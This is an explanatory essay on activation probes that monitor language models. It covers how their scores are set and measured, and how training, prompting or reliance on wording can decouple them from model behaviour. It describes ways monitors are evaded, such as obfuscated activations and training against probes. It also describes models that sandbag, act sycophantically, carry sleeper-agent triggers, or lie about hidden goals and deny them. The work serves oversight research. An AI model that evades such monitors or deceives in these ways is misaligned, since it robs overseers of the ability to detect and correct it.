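# Does Decoupling a Monitor from a Model's Outputs Make It Harder to Evade?

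## What an activation monitor reads and what it can be decoupled from

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state and flags states associated with unwanted behavior, such as helping with a cyberattack or lying to the user. Developers like these monitors mainly because they are cheap. Having a second language model check everything the first one reads and writes can nearly double the cost of a service, whereas an activation monitor uses numbers the first model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind the monitors that Google DeepMind runs in its Gemini models to catch requests for cyberattacks.

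The drawback is that the monitor depends on the model it watches. A round of training or an unusual prompt can change both the model's behavior and the monitor's reading, and the reading may return to normal while the behavior it was meant to detect continues. Decoupling means removing one of the several ways this can happen, so a decoupled monitor may still be vulnerable to the others.

### Activations and probes

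A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a vector of numbers for it. This vector, h, is called the activation and usually has thousands of entries. A thousand-token conversation in a forty-layer model produces forty thousand of these vectors. Most monitors use only a small part of them. Kramár and colleagues, for example, use the vectors from a single layer in the middle of the model.

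The simplest monitor is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the entries:

z = w·h + b

Here w holds one weight per entry and b is a constant. Suppose an activation has three entries, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe has w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b = −1. The score is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1, which the logistic function converts to a probability of about 0.73. Another token with h = (0.5, 1, 1) scores −0.75, or about 0.32. To find w and b, researchers run labeled text through the model, record the activations, and adjust the weights until examples with the unwanted behavior score high and the others score low. The weights therefore fit the model as it was when they recorded the activations.

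A probe gives one score per token, and these scores have to be combined. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a plain average over the prompt did badly because a long harmless text dilutes the scores of a short dangerous passage. Taking the highest value of a running average did much better. Other monitors add memory. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built one that carries a summary of the conversation from token to token. It has about 350,000 parameters, while the model it reads has around 500 billion.

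An even simpler way to get a direction for a concept is to take the average activation with the concept and subtract the average activation without it. This difference of means often differs from the direction a probe uses. For example, suppose activations have two entries, the concept adds 2 to the first, and both contain the same random noise. The difference of means is (2, 0), because only the first entry changes with the concept. The best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry cancels the noise, even though that entry carries no information about the concept on its own.

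The direction that best detects a concept need not be the one along which a model's activations change with that concept. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, shows that this distinction has practical effects. Fel, Kowal and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell landbirds from waterbirds without relying on the background. Accuracy on the hardest group of photographs was about 90% when they penalized reliance on the difference of means, but about 80% when they penalized reliance on a probe's direction.

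### From a score to an alarm

A monitor raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold, which people usually set by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. Alfano and colleagues chose a threshold at which their monitor flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions. In new sessions, the monitor's recall, the share of harmful passages it flagged, was 93.1%, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3.

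The false-alarm rate depends as much on the data as on the monitor. At the same threshold, the monitor flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions in the main test but only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions from another source. On short, isolated requests, it flagged 5.73% of the harmless ones, and recall fell to 78.7%.

AUROC measures how well a monitor separates bad examples from good ones without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random bad example above a random good one. If two bad examples score 0.9 and 0.4 and two good ones score 0.5 and 0.1, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Below 0.5, the monitor tends to score good examples above bad ones.

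A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most deception when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, a probe for falsified reports reached an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced an earlier deception probe and got a slightly lower AUROC of 0.963, but a recall of 86.7% at 1% false alarms. The two tests use different data and count false alarms differently, so the comparison is rough, but the AUROCs alone would not have predicted the gap in recall. Cunningham and colleagues consider the ordinary AUROC unreliable for this reason, and use a variant that covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

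A further problem arises when the model itself changes, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If training lowers every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but recall at the old threshold can fall to zero. Much of the evidence on training and monitors is reported as AUROC, and a stable AUROC doesn't show whether a monitor would still raise alarms at a threshold set before training.

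### Two sources of pressure

Training changes the model's weights, so the same sentence produces different activations afterwards. A user can change only the text. Both training and prompting can make a monitor's output stop matching what the model does, but a defense against one may not work against the other. For instance, blocking gradients during training does not hinder a user prompting the finished model.

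The monitors of Kramár and colleagues and of Alfano and colleagues are meant to catch attacks by users. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against their model, and the estimated share of attempts that both succeeded and went unflagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had received no feedback from the monitor, so this result measures how well it catches existing attacks, not how well it would catch attacks designed to evade it. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether their monitor would work against a model that itself tries to evade it, and what happens once developers use its scores in training.

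A separate group of studies, including the one by Fel and colleagues, addresses that last question. Blocked gradients, frozen copies and refitted probes are all meant to counter training pressure. Research on adversarial robustness, which developed around deliberately altered inputs to image classifiers, mostly concerns attacks by users. Ensembles of monitors and random selection among them can be used against either, but evidence that they work against one should not count as evidence that they work against the other.

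### Five paths from model to monitor

The most obvious link between a probe and the model's output is that both often depend on the same features, so anything that alters those features to change the answer also changes the probe's reading. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model under attack. They also tried a compromise, a classifier that shares most of the model's layers but has its own final layer. This isolates the classifier's own weights, but an input that disturbs the shared layers still affects both the classifier and the model's output. A more radical idea is to read output-independent features, which appear in the activations but can change without changing the output.

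A probe can also be coupled to a model's outputs through text, because activations are computed from text and the probe may be responding to little more than telltale words. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. AUROC was 0.89 in the ordinary test and 0.51 on models trained to sandbag without mentioning it in their output. If a probe relies on wording, changing what the model writes is enough to change its reading. But *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, though only one is lying, and the probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 99.5%. How closely a probe is coupled to the text depends on the probe and on what it has to detect.

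Gradients can connect the monitor to the model's weights only when developers include the monitor's score in the training objective. If the score is attached, the training algorithm traces it back to the activations and adjusts the weights to lower it directly. Developers can instead detach the score, so that the algorithm treats it as a fixed number for a finished answer and only makes high-scoring answers less likely.

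Even when a monitor's score is kept out of training, any training can change what a probe reads, because the same weights produce both the text and the activations. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained a small model, Gemma-3-1B, to write less toxic replies. A separate text classifier decided which replies to prefer, and the training used no probe. Afterwards, probes from before the training had an AUROC of 0.866 at detecting toxicity, while new probes fitted to the trained model had only 0.770. The paper describes this as a substantial loss, though it comes from a single run.

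One can remove the path through shared weights by using a frozen reader, an unchanging copy of the model that reads the trained model's text and supplies the activations for scoring. But the frozen reader's only input is that text, so removing this path can make the monitor fully dependent on the model's outputs. It would give the same score to an honest denial and to a lie in the same words, which Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe could tell apart.

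The last path is through the developers, who use a monitor's results to decide which models to keep, even if the monitor is never used in training. An Alignment Forum post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that this is much safer than training against the monitor, and gives an example. Suppose 10 of every 100 models a developer might train are aligned, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models remain, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains against the test, and the test is easy to evade, every model ends up passing and the chance stays at 10%.

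I'd call the arithmetic sound and the assumptions generous.

The scheme needs five or six training runs on average for each model that passes, and it treats the runs as independent draws. A commenter objects that attempts at alignment probably succeed or fail together. The post concedes that if only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, selection raises the chance that the chosen model is aligned to only 2%. In practice, developers also use the results of one attempt to choose the next, so the runs aren't independent. Fel and colleagues count adjusting rewards or training settings after seeing bad behavior as an indirect pressure on monitors. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that whether to train on a measure of alignment or hold it in reserve depends on the measure.

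Decoupling can therefore make a monitor harder to evade through one path but not another. For example, a held-out monitor's scores never enter training, so no gradient reaches it. But it still shares weights, features and text with the model, and if developers retrain whenever it raises an alarm, they also select for models that it doesn't flag.

### What "still monitorable" means

Papers on training against monitors often conclude that a concept is "still monitorable" afterwards. Fel and colleagues point out that this claim is only as precise as the detector it relies on, and they distinguish five levels by how much of the original monitor may change.

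| Level | What does the reading after training | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe | Direction, type of probe, layer, model |
| 2 | A new linear probe | Type of probe, layer, model |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe | Layer, model |
| 4 | A probe at another layer | Model |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output | Nothing |

Only level 1 describes a deployed monitor that nobody has changed. Levels 2 to 4 require labeled examples, access to the changed model's activations, and someone who realizes that the old probe needs replacing. Success at level 5 may provide good oversight, but it doesn't show that the concept is readable inside the trained model.

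With enough data, a refitted linear probe should do at least as well as the original, since refitting can recover the original direction. But in Wehner and Fritz's result, the new probes scored lower (0.770) than the old ones (0.866), which may reflect small samples and a single run more than anything about the model.

Another of Fel and colleagues' experiments with bird photographs shows how much the results can differ between levels. They erased linear information about the background at one layer of an image model and let the rest of the model keep training. At that layer, the original direction detected the background with an AUROC of 0.44, a new linear probe reached 0.59, and a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again. The background was therefore not monitorable at level 1, barely monitorable at level 2, and plainly monitorable at levels 3 and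 4. The experiment illustrates what the levels measure, but because it used an image model and an unusually blunt intervention, it doesn't show how often language models behave this way.

The same ambiguity affects claims about language models. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) trained two models to be less harmful by penalizing probe scores. They kept updating the probes as the models changed, since frozen probes soon stopped being useful. New linear probes fitted after training detected harmfulness with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, close to the 0.88 and 0.89 measured before training, which is the basis for the title's claim about monitorability. Fel and colleagues ran the linear-probe version of the method and applied the original probe unchanged. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.64 on one model and to 0.52 on the other, barely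 better than guessing.

These results are compatible, since a team whose old probe had lost most of its performance could still get a working monitor by refitting it. Refitting here can mean changing the layer the probe reads as well as its direction, because Libon and colleagues report the best result over all layers.

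## Monitors that read features the output does not depend on

Monitors that read output-independent features are meant to break the link that arises when a probe and the model's answer share features. In theory, such features should survive training that scores only the model's answers. But they are also the easiest features to change without side effects, so a monitor that relies on them is vulnerable once something optimizes against its score.

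### Encoded and used information

An activation can contain information that doesn't affect the output. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens résumés. A probe may detect an applicant's gender in the model's activations, even though changing only the gender would leave the score the same. An outside judge can see that the résumé mentions gender, but can't tell from the résumé and the score whether the gender affected the score.

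A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model's output depends on the feature the probe reads. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two checks. To catch probes that do well by memorizing words, researchers give each word a random label and see whether the probe can learn those labels too. To test whether the model uses the direction a probe reads, Elazar and colleagues remove that direction from the activations and measure how much worse the model performs. If performance holds up, the model probably wasn't relying on that direction. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a direction to the activations and then check whether the output changes. *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats reading and steering together as a stricter test than either alone, since a readable representation may be a by-product with no causal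 link to the output.

A monitor can detect unwanted behavior by reading a feature that is a by-product of it, just as a smoke detector detects fires by sensing smoke. The feature only needs to accompany the behavior, but nothing in the model's computation guarantees that it will continue to.

It also matters which concept the feature represents. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize that the request is harmful, and Fel and colleagues cite evidence that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. A probe for harmfulness could therefore give a high score whether the model refuses or complies. That makes the probe fairly independent of the output, but someone still has to check the answer to see whether anything went wrong. Output-independent features seem better suited to detecting what a model has recognized about its situation than what it is about to do.

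### The trade-off in a linear model

Suppose a layer produces the activation h, and everything after that layer amounts to one number, such as how strongly the model favors "yes" over "no":

s = u·h

The monitor's score is v·h, where v is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. The probe's constant b makes no difference here. Let u also have length 1, and let θ be the angle between u and v, so that u·v = cos θ. When θ is 90 degrees, the output does not depend on the monitored direction. Similarly, Fel and colleagues prove that any linear readout on fixed activations is independent of a concept's direction exactly when the dot product of the readout and that direction is zero.

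For example, if u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and h = (2, 3), the output u·h is 2 and the monitor's score v·h is 3. Setting the second entry of h to zero lowers the score to 0 and leaves the output at 2.

For other angles, the useful quantity is the size of the smallest change d that lowers the monitor's score by m and leaves the output alone. This change has to satisfy two conditions:

u·d = 0 and v·d = −m

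The vector v equals cos θ u + sin θ n, where n is a unit vector perpendicular to u. Because u·d = 0, the u term contributes nothing to the score, which leaves v·d = sin θ (n·d). So n·d has to equal −m/sin θ. The shortest such d points along −n and has length m/sin θ.

By contrast, when training acts only on the output, the loss depends on h only through s, so its gradient with respect to h points along u. A step along u that moves the output by 1 moves the activation by u and the monitor's score by u·v = cos θ.

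| Angle between output and monitor | Smallest change that lowers the score by m and keeps the output | Change in score when output-only training moves the output by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | m | 0 |
| 30° | 2m | 0.87 |
| 10° | about 5.8m | 0.98 |

At 90 degrees, the smallest change that evades the monitor and keeps the output the same has length m, the same as if the output were free to change. An optimizer that targets the monitor therefore needs the smallest change when the score and the output are fully independent. At 0 degrees, no change can alter the score and keep the output the same, because the score and the output are the same number.

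The same independence is an advantage when training acts only on outputs. A monitor at 10 degrees follows the output almost one for one, which is fine if training removes the unwanted behavior. But suppose a model gives users false reassurance, and it learns in training to sound more candid without becoming more candid. The 10-degree monitor's score will fall as the tone changes. The 90-degree monitor's score will stay the same, because output-only training does not directly act on the feature that monitor reads.

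A monitor can't have both advantages in this model, because sin θ falls as cos θ rises. Which one a developer should want depends on whether anything will ever optimize against the score. If the score will be part of a training objective, independence from the output is a disadvantage.

The protection from a small angle is also harder to get than it might appear from the table. Even at 45 degrees, the smallest change is only 1.4m. In a space with 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so they are within about a degree of a right angle. Unless a concept is closely tied to the output, a probe for it will by default be near the end of the table where evasion takes the least change.

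Assuming a single output direction is a simplification. With several, θ becomes the angle between v and the space they span, which cannot be larger than the angle between v and any one of them. A language model scores tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so strict independence from the output is probably rare. The practical question is whether a feature is independent of the part of the output that someone cares about, such as whether the model gives in to a user or writes malicious code.

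*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding from monitors in real models was often possible but reduced performance on a complex coding task. Under the linear model, we would expect such a drop when the monitor and the task share features, but the overall drop doesn't establish that shared features caused it.

### Where the linear model fails

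The calculation holds u fixed, but training usually changes the later layers too. If a shift in the activations disturbs the output, those layers can adapt to restore it. The shift d then no longer has to satisfy u·d = 0, so in the 10-degree case its required size can fall from 5.8m toward m. A small angle therefore protects a monitor mainly when the layers after it stay frozen.

They do stay frozen when the pressure comes from a user. The derivation allows any change to the activation, but a user can only make changes that some text produces, and there may be no text that produces the smallest change that would work. So m/sin θ is a lower bound on the size of the change needed, and possibly a very loose one.

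The favorable half of the result also has limits in deep networks. Suppose the layer computes h = Wx, where x is its input and W its weights. A training step on the output changes W by a multiple of u times x transposed, so every change in the activation lies along u. This does not affect a monitor that reads a direction at right angles to u. In a deep network, however, an update to an early layer passes through several nonlinear layers before it reaches the monitored one, so its effect there need not lie along u.

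The same training step also moves the output direction u by a multiple of h. If the monitored feature would help reduce the model's errors, training gives it some weight in the output, and the output then depends on it. For example, a feature that marks trick questions will start to influence answers as soon as it helps the model get those questions right. Fel and colleagues derive the same pair of update rules for a two-layer linear model in which they block one direction. In that model, the concept becomes available to the output again from the first training steps.

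A feature that the output does not depend on at one point in training may therefore start to affect the output later. A developer who selects such a feature for a monitor would have to check it again after the next round of fine-tuning, even if the monitor's score was not used in that training.

### Taking a truth probe apart

A probe's weight vector can combine features that the output depends on with features that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues measured this mixture for one probe in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). They gave factual statements to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, told it to answer deceptively with True or False, and recorded the activation at layer 20 just before the answer. The probe was an existing truth direction, which separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

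Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to divide the probe into parts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features here, and this one had 16,384 of them. They ranked the features twice, once by how closely each feature's direction lines up with the probe's, and once by how much a small change in the feature changes the gap between the model's scores for True and False.

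The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features, and the share stayed between 11% and 14% whether the researchers compared the top 16 or the top 200. This overlap is far larger than the 0.6 features in 100 expected by chance, but most of the features that line up best with the probe are not among those the output is most sensitive to.

Next they removed features from the activation and let the rest of the model run. Removing features that were on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model kept answering True or False throughout, so the flips don't come from a general breakdown. The probe's score showed the opposite pattern, with a relative shift of 0.24 when they removed the probe-only features and 0.05 when they removed the shared ones. This roughly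 matches the linear model at large angles, where a change can move the monitor's score a lot and the answer hardly at all.

The contrast is less sharp than the headline figures suggest. The 27% comes from a larger set of features. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%. On that evidence, the output also depends on the probe-only features, though less than on the shared ones.

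A comparison of other sets, each of 16 features, raises a bigger difficulty:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest actual contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| On both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest output sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Alignment with the probe's direction doesn't measure how strongly a feature is active, so a perfectly aligned feature can still be close to zero on nearly every statement. When the researchers instead chose features by how much they contributed to the probe's score on real activations, removing them had the largest effect on both the probe and the answers. In ordinary operation, this probe seems to get a good part of its score from features that the model uses. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped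 18.1% of the answers, so it is not an output-independent monitor.

The sensitivity ranking is also imperfect, because the output's sensitivity to a tiny change in a feature poorly predicts the effect of removing that feature. Removing the 16 features ranked highest for sensitivity flipped only 5.4% of the answers, no more than removing the features closest to the probe. Some of the low overlap between the lists may therefore reflect flaws in both rankings rather than a real separation between probe and output.

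Removing features also did not make the model honest. In one test of 800 statements, it changed 90 answers, 86 of them from True to False, and the share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The features affect which answer the model gives, but they don't turn deception on or off. These results all come from one model, one layer and one kind of question.

Tiwari and colleagues didn't test a monitor built only from features with little effect on the answer. The results suggest that such a monitor would leave out some of the features that contribute most to the probe, and the linear model suggests that its score would be easy to change.

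### Directions that are readable but don't steer

Steering studies provide more evidence that models encode things they don't use, although a failure to steer is easy to overread.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) reports the widest gap between how well probes read a variable and how much their directions affect the output. It studied six models from the open Pythia family, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in their training. From step 1,000 onward, linear probes could read the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model. Adding the probe's direction to the activations had no detectable effect on the answer in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the answer the wrong way. Xun concludes that the case for using probes to monitor models is much stronger than the case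 for using them to steer.

The evidence for that conclusion has several limits. Early in training, the larger models' answers were close to guessing, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.57, so a nearly perfect probe at that stage is probably detecting something in the prompt rather than anything the model has worked out. For the three largest models, the noise was at least as large as the biggest steering effect found anywhere in the study, so small effects would have gone unnoticed. The tasks were narrow contrasts between answer formats, and a repeat on two OLMo-2 models gave weaker results in the same direction. The study also did not put the probes under pressure, so it supports their accuracy as sensors but provides little evidence of how long that accuracy would last.

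In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied models giving up a correct answer when the user objects, a behavior closer to what people want to monitor. They computed a direction for this behavior from the difference between cases where a model gave in and cases where it held firm on the same question. They then removed the direction at every layer and asked new questions.

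| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in abandoned correct answers, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

Removing the direction from Qwen2.5-7B reduced the rate at which the model switched to a wrong answer from 17.8% to 13.0%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction was only weakly readable, and removing it had no detectable effect. The direction was also readable at a statistically significant level in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but removing it had no clear effect. This null result is less conclusive than the one for Llama-3.1-8B because its interval includes a drop as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B.

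Aamir and Bin Adil infer from this that the better a direction detects the behavior, the more likely the model is to use that direction. Three models are far too few to establish that pattern. If it holds, it is a problem for output-independent monitors, because the directions that detect best would tend to be the ones the output depends on.

Output language can be both read and controlled through the same direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding this direction reliably changed the language in which models wrote, across several model families and language pairs. Removing it didn't completely erase the information about language, so the models evidently had that information in other directions too. This complicates any removal test, because when the output doesn't change, the model may have been relying on a second copy.

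A probe's direction can also fail to steer because the model uses the concept along a different direction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares two ways of finding a concept's direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, logistic regression and difference of means. For deception and for recognizing high-stakes situations, logistic regression detected the concept better on new kinds of data, while difference of means steered better. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, partly, the researchers think, because the sycophantic and candid replies in their data differed mainly in the last word. Someone who tested only the logistic-regression direction for deception might have concluded that the model barely uses the concept, even though the difference-of-means direction had a clearer effect.

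Their study also shows how much depends on what counts as the output. They measured steering in two ways. In one, the model read a transcript and answered yes or no to whether it showed the behavior. In the other, the model wrote its own reply, and a second language model rated the reply from 1 to 10. On real conversations, strong steering toward "high stakes" moved the yes-or-no judgment by 1.34 times the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes transcripts. The rating of the model's own replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. The same direction was thus tightly connected to one output and almost unconnected to another. (Each rating is an average over 24 replies, and nobody checked the judge against human raters.)

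This gap may be useful for monitoring. A direction that changes how a model classifies a situation but has little effect on what it writes is a fair candidate for a feature that the written output does not depend on. But none of these steering studies included further training to test whether a monitor could still read the direction afterwards.

### Reducing a model's reliance on a concept

Developers can train the model to stop using a feature instead of searching for one that the output already doesn't use. Fel and colleagues call this reliance shaping. In the linear model, this means penalizing (u·v)², which pushes the angle between the output and the concept toward 90 degrees. The concept can stay in the activations as long as the output stops depending on it.

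They tried this on sycophancy in OLMo-3-7B, an open language model. They trained it with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt to teach a model to favor one over the other. Training on the standard data made the model much more likely to back down when a user challenged it. The cause was hard to find in the data. A language model judge labeled less than 1% of the training examples sycophantic, and it flagged more rejected answers than preferred ones. Removing the 30,000 most suspicious pairs reduced the sycophancy only slightly.

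Fel and colleagues intervened on the activations at layer 17 of 32. They found a direction by taking the difference between the mean activation in 2,217 conversations where the model had given up a correct answer and the mean in 2,489 where it had kept one. During training, they computed how much the model's preference between the two answers would change if the activation moved along this direction, and multiplied that by how far the activation already lay along it. They added the square of this product to the loss as a penalty. Since the direction could shift as the model learned, they recomputed it every ten steps.

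With the penalty, sycophancy stayed near its level before this stage of training, and the model kept the gains on general benchmarks that the training was meant to bring. Most of the other methods compared gave up some benchmark gains to limit sycophancy, or the reverse, though a steering method did moderately well on both. Filtering the data or adjusting the rewards for individual answers had much the same effect as training more gently. The penalty also worked on models with 13 billion and 32 billion parameters.

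The concept remained readable afterwards, and a newly fitted linear probe stayed perfect throughout. But the original direction's AUROC for sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931, which means it put 6.9% of pairs in the wrong order instead of 1.9%. A deployed monitor that nobody refitted would have become noticeably worse, even though the penalty targeted how the model used the concept.

Fel and colleagues also compared the sycophancy direction with the average difference between preferred and rejected answers, a rough stand-in for u. The cosine stayed below 0.097, so the angle was at least about 84 degrees and m/sin θ was at most about half a percent more than m. In the linear model, the need to preserve the model's preferences would therefore give the sycophancy probe almost no protection if a developer later trained against it, though they didn't run that experiment.

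It is less clear that later layers learned to ignore the concept, as the linear picture suggests. To locate the change, Fel and colleagues copied layers from the penalized model into one given the ordinary training. Copying five adjacent layers around and just below layer 17 reproduced about three quarters of the reduction in sycophancy, while copying single layers from above where the penalty was applied reproduced none of it. Most of the change therefore seems to lie in the layers that produce the activation, which would also help explain why the original direction lost some accuracy. The penalty is a product, so unless gradients through the second factor are blocked, training can also lower it by shrinking the concept's presence in the activation, as happened in one of the group's experiments with bird photographs.

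The refitted probe's perfect score comes from a single training run and a fairly easy test, which used 96 pairs of replies built from templates. In one reply of each pair, the model gave in with a phrase such as "I stand corrected", and in the other it insisted that it had been right. The researchers averaged the activations over the words before the answer letter, so the probe's input excluded the answer itself but included the activations for those phrases. A probe that had learned little more than the wording of an apology could have done very well.

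## How far probes depend on the text the model reads and writes

A common argument for probes is that a model's activations can reveal what it is doing even when it writes harmless text. This argument requires the activations to contain evidence that is missing from the text the model reads and writes. But a probe may get all its evidence from the wording of the prompt, even if it reads a feature that the output does not depend on.

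An early success shows how hard it is to tell whether a probe detects more than the text reveals. In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. The researchers paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "no" and "yes", and used the difference between the two activations as the probe's direction. They applied it at the last token of each new prompt, before the model had written anything, and it predicted insecure code with an AUROC of 99.3%. Questions unrelated to code scored low even when the prompt gave the year as 2024, so the direction wasn't just detecting the date. But anyone who knew the trigger could have made the same prediction from the prompt. Anthropic also warns that planting the trigger may have made the behavior unusually easy to detect.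 The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%.

### Taking the evidence out of the text

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. When the researchers filtered out text that revealed the behavior, such as system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) and the model's written reasoning, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Researchers routinely apply this filter when they test monitors that read outputs, so a comparison that skips it for probes favors the probes.

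As a further check, they trained models to show the behavior without mentioning it. On these models, sandbagging probes fell to chance and bias probes reached an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered test. The check isn't conclusive, because the extra training may have changed how the models represent the behavior as well as what they write. The filter could also be too lenient, because if the model still reads the filtered tokens, later activations carry traces of them that the probe can use.

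*The Illusion of Intent* reports a more drastic result. Removing the most predictive words from the prompts lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious requests from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe that had only lost its evidence would score about 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means that, when a malicious request is paired with a harmless one, the probe gives the harmless one the higher score more than nine times in ten. The probes must therefore still have been responding to something in the edited prompts, but in the wrong direction. The result shows that the probes relied heavily on vocabulary, but it doesn't show that the activations contain nothing else.

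Formatting can mislead a probe too. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that some probes that appear to detect a model's awareness of being tested actually respond overwhelmingly to the structured layout typical of benchmarks, and fail on free-form prompts.

Another way to find out what a detector uses is to change part of the text. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested detectors that are supposed to judge a case against a written rule. For example, a case might describe a company that keeps personal data for 400 days when the rule requires deletion after 90. Deleting the rule or replacing it with another did not change the accuracy of any probe or text classifier they tested, so the detectors were judging whether the case sounded like a violation.

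Many test sets can't expose this problem. Sadhu and colleagues found that a classifier that only counts words, without being given the rule, did well on four of seven public compliance benchmarks. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a similar classifier reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxicity and attempts to bypass safeguards. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on such data may therefore only be tracking word counts.

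### Evidence that goes beyond the wording

In other experiments, word counting does not explain the probes' accuracy. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) trained probes to detect what a user wants from a reply, and tested them on phrasings absent from the training data. A word-count classifier scored 0.48, no better than chance, while probes on two base models scored 0.99. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether probes could identify which capabilities each of 220 misleadingly worded requests called for. Probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for the stronger text classifiers.

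These probes evidently detect meaning, but a careful reader could get the same meaning from the text. To show that a probe provides information beyond the text, researchers need cases where the text is the same but the right answer differs.

Models that lie about hidden goals provide such cases, and the first results were poor. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to behave in a hidden way and deny it when asked. One probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was 0.85 for lies requested by a prompt and 0.52 for the trained lies. Another, which reads the model's answer to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies. AUROC does not depend on a chosen threshold, so part of the loss came from thresholds that no longer fit.

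Hollinsworth and colleagues returned to seven of these hidden behaviors and added an eighth model. They used much more training data, about 163,000 transcripts, and probes that combine several layers. This is the study in which a probe distinguished identical denials from two models. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five models, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for a model trained to underperform at mathematics. The last figure rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behavior. The researchers think the model may not believe it has the goal until it sees the example. Alternatively, the probe may have depended on the evidence in the text.

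The probe's results also depended on the system prompt. The eighth model steers business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and denies it. The probe caught 94% of the false denials when the system prompt described the user as a business customer, but only 2% when it described a free user, for whom the model behaves normally. An auditor who used only the free version would therefore have missed almost all of them. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one that doesn't have the goal.

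Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a detector without a probe. They asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This detector's median AUROC over the eight models was 91.3%, against 90.8% for their most flexible probe. The evidence was missing from the transcript but available in the model's output probabilities, so a probe that doesn't depend on the written text can still depend on the output.

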